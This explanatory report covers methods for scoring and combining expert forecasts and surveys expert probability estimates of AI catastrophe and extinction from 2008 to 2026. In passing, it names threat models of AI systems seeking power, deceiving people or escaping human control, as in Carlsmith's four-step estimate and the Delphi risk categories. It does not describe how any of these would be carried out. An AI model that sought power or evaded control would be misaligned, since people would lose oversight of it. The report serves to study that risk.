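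Scoring is meant to discourage vagueness, lack of effort and wishful thinking. Someone who exaggerates a danger to draw attention to it will lose points. But prizes can distort forecasts. If only the top few people win money, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning with an extreme answer than with an honest one, because cautious forecasts rarely finish at the top.

Tournaments also handle policy questions badly. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give an example using conditional forecasts, which are forecasts that assume something else happens. Suppose forecasters estimate deaths from COVID-19 if the government orders people to wear masks, and again if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes masks save lives may still expect more deaths with the order, because governments are more likely to issue one when an outbreak is severe. The difference between the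 two estimates therefore doesn't measure the effect of masks. Forecasts of how likely an AI disaster is if governments pause AI development have the same problem, since a pause might come only after something alarming had happened. To avoid this, Karger and colleagues tell forecasters to assume the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes.

### The repeated panel

LEAP asks the same people five or six questions about once a month and plans to repeat some questions every year. If the average answer rises between two separate surveys, either people have changed their minds or different people have replied, and researchers can distinguish these by surveying the same people each time. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

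LEAP's organisers also try to correct for differences between the experts who take part and the group they set out to represent. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of the target group. Only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of the target group. The organisers gave more weight to under-represented groups and less to over-represented ones, and their main results barely changed. This suggests that the imbalance in those traits had little effect on the results, but weighting can't correct for traits the organisers did not record, such as how alarmed people were before they were invited.

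Members also drop out. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. Forecasters can misread even carefully worded questions. The organisers had to discard one about AI in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

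Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

LEAP uses the Brier score for probabilities, where lower is better, and other rules for quantities. These rules are all "proper", which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. Under the Brier score, someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. They can expect 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain of rain. Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 100%, which it calls the Brier Index.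 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that always forecasting 50% scores 50% on this scale and perfect foresight scores 100%.

None of this works for a question about 2100, because the formula needs a value for o and nobody will have one for more than seventy years. Until then, the organisers can't identify the better forecasters or pay them, and the forecasters can't learn from their mistakes. Questions about extinction are even harder to reward, because only people who said it was unlikely could ever collect a prize. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk and proposes scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

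### Reciprocal scoring

Their preferred method is reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had described the year before. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median answer and earns more the closer the prediction is, so the organisers can pay them immediately, even for a question about the next century.

It may look like a reward for conformity. The argument for it is that if the other team is skilled and is trying to find the truth, the best prediction of its answer is one's own best estimate of the truth. Karger and colleagues express this as a payoff:

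Payoff = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

The forecast is f, the truth is θ, and the other forecasters' average is m. The weight α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster's best guess at θ is also their best guess at m, so reporting it honestly maximises the payoff from both being right and matching the others. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

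The weakness of rewarding agreement is that people can also agree without making an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers agree. They could all put down zero without thinking, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all work hard and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the work, they can no longer win with a lazy answer, and the only stable outcome is for all three to answer 500 million.

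Private information is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read an obscure but important article may leave it out of their forecast, assuming that the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues address this with large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 opponents independently has a 10% chance of discovering the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers have to keep team membership secret.

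To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public in early June 2021 to forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly offered each person a prize for a good Brier score, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The median error score, where lower is better, was −0.53 with the Brier prize, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each person's forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier prize but still better than the lottery.

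So people do make more effort when the prize depends on a respected panel's answers. But the experiment differed from the intended use. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that participants were predicting a separate panel of experts, not one another, and that it is not yet known whether the method works as well elsewhere. The questions also resolved in less than a month.

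For questions about AI catastrophe, the hardest assumption to accept is that the other team is unbiased. If a forecaster thinks that team is too relaxed or too alarmed about AI, their best strategy is to predict its mistaken forecast. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be biased, but nobody has a record on questions about 2100. Two teams that make the same mistake will also score very well. LEAP's organisers are considering reciprocal scoring for questions they can't otherwise settle, but used no such method in the first three waves.

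### Five answers, one number

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. With an even number of experts, the median is halfway between the two middle answers.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts:

Mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 63.1% / 5 = 12.6%

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The odds for 50% are 1, and for 10% they are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The analyst multiplies all the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

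G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

The five odds are roughly 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000023, and the fifth root of that is 0.0297, which converts to a pooled probability of 2.9%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, so a very low answer can count for as much as a very high one.

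| Answers included | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Without the 50% | 1.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Without the 0.1% | 6% | 15.8% | 6.5% |

The expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the 12.6 percentage points in the mean. Without that answer, the mean falls by almost three-quarters, the geometric mean by more than half, and the median by a quarter. Removing the lowest answer instead more than doubles the geometric mean and the median but changes the mean much less. With hundreds of experts, removing one answer matters much less, but removing a group of very worried or very relaxed experts can have the same effect.

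The mean barely changes when a small probability becomes much smaller. If the lowest expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, a hundred times lower, the mean would still be 12.6%, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.2%. However, because the geometric mean multiplies the answers together, a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, whatever the other experts think. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows a common convention of returning 0% in that case, or 50% if another expert has answered 100%, but neither would be a sensible estimate of the risk from AI.

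### When each rule is right

The best way to combine estimates depends partly on why the experts disagree. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the mean is correct when exactly one of several experts or models applies and nobody knows which. If a minister thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right theory of AI, there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50%. That chance alone contributes 10 percentage points to the overall estimate, so an estimate of 2% or 3% would be inconsistent with the minister's view. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers the same situation with two experts who say 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

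The mean also suits calculations of expected harm. An expert's expected death toll is their probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. If the five experts agree on that number, multiplying it by the mean of their probabilities, rather than the median or geometric mean, gives the average of their expected death tolls.

Experts may also each hold a different piece of evidence about the same question. Tammet and colleagues show that if the experts began with the same view and their evidence is independent, the analyst should multiply the odds without taking a root. For two forecasts of 30% and 80%, starting from even odds, this gives 63%, compared with 55% for the mean and 57% for the geometric mean of the odds. Multiplying the five experts' odds would give about 2 in 100 million. That is absurd for AI, where everyone has read much the same papers, and the result depends heavily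 on whether the experts' reasons are independent. The geometric mean is a compromise that doesn't treat each new expert as new evidence.

Probably none of these descriptions fits AI experts exactly. They share most of their evidence but interpret it through different theories, at least one of which must be badly wrong. To the extent that they disagree about theory, the case for using the mean is stronger, even though a few extreme answers can push it up more easily than the other figures.

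### What the AI studies report

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 points between five levels of harm, and they report the mean for each level. These means add up to 100, but medians may not. For example, if three experts each put all their points on a different level, the median for every level is zero.

LEAP mostly reports medians. Its organisers use means for two questions in which experts divide 100% between several scenarios, for the same reason as Saeri and colleagues. They also pool every expert's full range of forecasts into a single distribution, which shows how much of the spread comes from individual uncertainty and how much from disagreement between experts. Across the first three waves, each accounted for about half of the spread.

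When most people give low answers and a few give very high ones, as often happens with questions about catastrophes, the mean lies above the median. For the five experts, the two differ by a factor of six. A reader therefore can't tell which panel is more worried by comparing a Delphi mean with a LEAP median.

### Giving better judges more weight

All the rules so far give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model", published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

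Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below the lowest of the three numbers, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss that pattern by at least as much through bad luck. A separate information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can be right by saying "between zero and a billion". The weight is the product of the two:

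Weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

Combined probability = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Calibration usually affects an expert's weight more than information does. An expert with a calibration score of 0.6 and an information score of 1 has a weight of 0.6. One who gives very narrow ranges that often miss might score 0.01 for calibration and 3 for information, for a weight of 0.03. If the tests gave the five experts, ordered from the lowest answer to the highest, 10%, 40%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the total weight, the combined probability would be 5%.

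Hemming and colleagues agree that past performance on closely related tasks is the best guide to who will judge well, and that organisers rarely have records of it. Closely related tasks are hard to find for AI catastrophe. Experts can be tested on their predictions of next year's benchmark scores or electricity use, but those who predict these well may be no better at judging whether humanity would lose control of a very capable system. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it will use questions that resolve by 2030 to check whether the better forecasters hold different views on long-term risk. This would show what good forecasters believe about that risk, but not whether they are right.

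### Which rule predicts best

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that averaging forecasts mathematically guarantees a Brier score no worse than the average of the individual scores. If two people say 20% and 60% and the event happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16 (lower is better), an average of 0.40. Their mean forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The person who said 60% still did better, so the guarantee is only that the mean does at least as well, on average, as a group member picked at random.

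Among the rules for combining forecasts, the geometric mean of odds has been slightly more accurate on questions that have resolved. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters, and the geometric mean of odds outperformed the mean and the median. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with every forecaster counted equally, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule's score by more than these differences. For forecasts made by AI models, *ForecastBench* (2024) reports scores of 0.194 for the geometric mean and 0.197 for the median, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

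Satopää and colleagues improved the results further by "extremising", which means moving the combined forecast away from 50%. Each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows and so tends to be too cautious. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a combined forecast needs this correction more often than not, though it sometimes makes the forecast worse. Extremising made little difference on the Metaculus questions.

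When experts estimate quantities, IDEA analysts usually average their lowest values, best guesses and highest values separately. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 73 elicitation studies in 2017 and found that this performed poorly compared with averaging complete probability distributions. This is because averaging the limits can produce a range that every expert considers wrong. If one expert says 1 to 3 and another says 7 to 9, for example, the result is 4 to 6. Hemming and colleagues still averaged the values separately because it is simpler, but called for more research.

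There are good reasons to doubt that these results apply to rare catastrophes. One is that the rules give almost the same answer on ordinary questions. For forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60%, the mean is 40% and the geometric mean of odds is 39%, so a rule can win a tournament without being tested on forecasts as far apart as 0.1% and 50%.

Rare events also provide very little evidence about which forecasters are accurate. If 100 unrelated events each have a 1% chance of happening, there is a 37% chance that none of them occurs. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.1% for each event gets a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1%, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. There is no set of a hundred comparable AI catastrophes on which to test a rule for combining forecasts.

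Extremising, which moves a combined estimate away from 50%, is especially risky here. Multiplying the logarithm of the odds by 1.5, a typical amount, reduces the five experts' 2.9% to 0.5%. This makes sense if the experts each had separate grounds for thinking the catastrophe unlikely and understated their confidence, but it creates false confidence if they all relied on the same argument.

Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's final answer next to the combined figure. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so readers who prefer medians to means can calculate the medians.

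## What probabilities do experts give for an AI catastrophe?

Median estimates of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 mostly fall between 2% and 12%. The medians for human extinction are lower, from about 0.4% to 5%. Researchers collected these figures between 2008 and 2026 by asking different people about different events, so some of the spread comes from differences in the questions.

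People in the field also share personal estimates, which they call "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some people show how they reached their number. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from a 2022 tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, sets out four steps behind an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build highly capable, goal-directed systems by 2070, and 80% that they will have strong incentives to use them. He then gave 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and 65% that some of the dangerous ones will seek power in ways that do about a trillion dollars of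 damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the chance of all four, about 14%. Critics can dispute each of the four numbers, but the result is still one person's judgement. A trillion dollars is also only a tenth of Cernev's threshold for a global catastrophe.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

The oldest survey figures come from an informal questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the medians for six of the causes:

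| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median probability for nuclear war falls from 30% for a million deaths to 1% for extinction. The median for AI only halves over the same range, and is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Participants apparently thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, although the two medians may reflect different people's answers. They also rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. Willis and colleagues did not include nanotechnology among the six hazards they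 compared in 2024.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would push the medians up if some of them meant zero. They don't give the number of replies. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they were probably more worried about it than most researchers.

A later survey, conducted in 2012–13 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), produced a much larger number. Experts put the chance that machines with high-level intelligence turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. This figure includes outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

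### Surveys of machine-learning authors

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known series of surveys, which go to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

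The median for "extremely bad" was 5% all three times. In 2016, the medians were 25% for "good" and 20% for "extremely good", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The median for "extremely good" had fallen to 10% by 2022. Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers about the same five outcomes in 2019, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

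The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but fewer respondents gave high probabilities in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

Most respondents had mixed expectations. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

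Grace and colleagues also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent one at random. The table shows the answers from 2023. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| What the respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
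|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The estimate in the second row should not be higher than the one in the first, because extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But with groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of three percentage points between the means. Describing a specific way for things to go wrong probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%, though only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions.

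The difference between the medians overstates how much respondents' answers differed. Many respondents choose a round number, either 5% or 10%, so a small change in the answers can move the median from one to the other. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents said 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did.

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Both measures cover extinction and also outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose any say over their future, as do Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe. Two of the three versions of the question set no deadline, so a respondent could have been thinking of a catastrophe in the year 2500.

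Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, since only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have left when they saw the questions on extinction. The best evidence against the suspicion is that people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure. This doesn't make it a good forecast, since people who have barely considered a question may pick a small round number.

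Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts had not released the results when it published the *FAQ*. The 2023 figures are now three years old, and respondents gave them when GPT-4 was new.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to get more careful answers. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the others studied nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. Over four stages, participants worked with teammates to revise their forecasts and written reasons. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other participants' forecasts.

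The organisers asked separately about catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as LEAP, and extinction, which meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
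| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. The ratios for 2030 are 35 and 200, but both groups' probabilities for that date are very small. Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, whereas in the Oxford survey a billion deaths and extinction had the same median.

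The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction is imprecise because it comes from only 29 people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, while the superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75%. The higher estimates didn't come only from people who work on AI. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave a median of 2%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

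*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion over four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored some of the tournament's short-run forecasts.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth by this measure gave a median probability of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. That top fifth was only five people, which is too few to rely on.

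 Superforecasters as a whole also did well on this measure mainly because they predicted other superforecasters accurately, and many of them know one another.

After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with the same people's 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate if AGI arrives, but some or all of the apparent increase may come from a broader question. The follow-up question did not name AI as the cause of extinction, and superforecasters in the main tournament had already put extinction from any cause at 1%.

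### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

The newest estimates come from LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the tournament's AI specialists. When the panel began, they included 119 people in AI policy, 76 in industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute kept the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe but asked for conditional forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe:

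| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the risk increases more than twelvefold, but by less than one percentage point.

The timing of the risk also differs. Treating the three rapid-scenario medians as one person's forecast gives a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. In the slow scenario, the yearly risk would rise from about 0.02% before 2030 to 0.05% between 2030 and 2050. This makes sense if slow progress both delays the most dangerous systems and makes a catastrophe less likely.

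The institute's summary of the wave gives only the experts' medians for this question. The superforecasters may not have been far less worried than the experts this time, since they gave a higher probability (70% against 62%) to a much smaller AI harm event by 2050.

### What the conditional forecasts mean

The 10% figure is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid. It doesn't include any judgement about how likely rapid progress is. To get an overall probability, a forecaster has to weight each scenario by its own probability. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of the rapid scenario and a 70% chance of the slow one, and who agrees with the median expert about both, should say:

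0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Actual progress could also fall between the two scenarios, and the forecaster would then need a third estimate. The calculation works for one person's probabilities but may not work for a panel's medians, because the expert with the median estimate for one scenario may not have the median estimate for the other.

In LEAP's first results, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world was closest to the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this figure as the scenario's probability, but corrected its description after readers objected. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose the rapid scenario. Using 23% as the missing weight would therefore be a mistake.

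A second mistake, the same one as with the forecasts about mask orders, is to treat the gap between the scenarios as the effect of faster progress. Suppose that what really matters is whether the great powers are in an arms race. With a race, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 12%, and without one it is 1%, however fast AI improves. Suppose also that there is a race in 80% of the worlds with rapid progress, but in only 10% of those with slow progress. The forecasts should then be:

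Rapid: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 1% = 9.8%

Slow: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%

These are almost exactly LEAP's figures for 2100, yet in this example slowing AI down without ending the race would not save anyone. Both optimists and pessimists among the forecasters wrote that speed matters because faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But the medians don't show how much of the eight-point gap comes from speed rather than from other things that tend to accompany it. The institute claims only that the scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

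Forecasters also disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protective rules.

### AI's share of the total risk

In 2022, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but less likely to cause extinction. Their median probabilities for a catastrophe were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for natural and engineered pathogens together. For extinction, the medians were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons and about 0.01% for pathogens. The superforecasters also gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded compared with the older dangers.

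Experts of all kinds in the tournament gave a median probability of 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and superforecasters gave a median of 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The medians for extinction were 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters.

LEAP's experts gave AI a larger role, at least if progress is rapid. In that scenario, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 15% from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total estimate. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

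Dividing 10% by 15% also gives 67%, but the two methods need not agree. Imagine a panel of three:

| Expert | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 13% | 92% |
| Median | 10% | 15% | 25% |

The medians for AI and for any cause are the same as LEAP's, and dividing the first by the second gives 67%. Yet the median expert attributes only a quarter of the total risk to AI. The results differ because the median estimate for AI is B's, while the median for any cause is A's. Subtracting the medians is also misleading, because it suggests a 5% risk from everything other than AI, whereas these three experts put it at 13%, 30% and 1%.

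The share also depends on whether a catastrophe counts as AI-related when AI amplifies another danger. The LEAP experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming part of every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw large risks that would exist even without AI. If a false alarm from an AI system started a nuclear war, the first group would probably blame AI, while the second might blame nuclear weapons.

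### Which estimates can be compared

Two estimates are comparable only if they concern roughly the same event, deadline and assumptions. All the figures below are medians.

| Year and respondents | Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Median | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, Oxford conference | At least 1 billion dead | 2100 | 5% | 2022 catastrophe forecasts, loosely, because there is no five-year limit |
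| 2008, Oxford conference | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2022 extinction forecasts, loosely |
| 2016, 2022 and 2023, machine-learning authors | "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | 5% each time | One another, and 2019 |
| 2019, machine-learning authors | Same as above | None | 2% | 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| 2022 and 2023, machine-learning authors | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% both times | Each other |
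| 2022 and 2023, machine-learning authors | Same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% both times | Each other |
| 2023, machine-learning authors | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | The other 2023 wordings, to see the effect of the question |
| 2022, superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | AI experts in the same tournament |
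| 2022, AI experts | Same as above | 2100 | 12% | Superforecasters in the same tournament |
| 2022, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | AI experts in the same tournament |
| 2022, AI experts | Same as above | 2100 | 3% | Superforecasters in the same tournament |
| 2026, LEAP experts | More than 10% of humanity dead within five years, assuming slow progress | 2100 | 2% | The rapid scenario; 2022 catastrophe forecasts only loosely, because those assume no scenario |
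| 2026, LEAP experts | Same, assuming rapid progress | 2100 | 10% | The slow scenario; 2022 catastrophe forecasts only loosely, for the same reason |

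## Which AI risks do experts rate as most severe over the next five years?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues (June 2026) is one of the few attempts to rank many AI risks on a single scale. Its 272 specialists rated two risks as most severe: dangerous AI capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they thought each had about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. LEAP's experts gave a far lower probability for the same year, but LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires the death of a tenth of humanity, while a loss of $100 billion is enough under the Delphi study's definition.

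### The panel and its task

The organisers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached experts through professional networks and posted a form where anyone could volunteer. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and only two were in Africa. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at a university, and nine people worked at a leading AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no say in the analysis.

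The 24 risks are the categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier lists. Some of the 24 are harms, such as fraud, loss of privacy and environmental damage. Others are conditions that make harm more likely, such as weak regulation or a race between AI developers.

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to build weapons or break into computer systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as deception, persuasion and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or an AI system acting against human wishes. An AI-designed pathogen could fall under both.

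For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional safeguards, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed cost-effective efforts by governments and companies. The experts could consider ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, environmental damage, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.

### Two ways to rank the risks

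Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity. They number the levels from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiply each number by the share of points it received, and add up the results. Two imaginary experts show what this average can hide:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 3.45 |
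| Expert B | 0 | 5 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 3.45 |

Expert A thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as expert B does, but also thinks the risk is more likely to cause little harm, so their mean ratings are the same. The mean also treats every step on the scale as equal. "Substantial" harm stops at 99 deaths and "catastrophic" harm starts at a million, yet they are only two points apart. A government that mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should look at the probability of a catastrophe rather than the mean.

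The table gives both measures for seven of the risks. The business-as-usual figure for environmental harm and the mitigated figure for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
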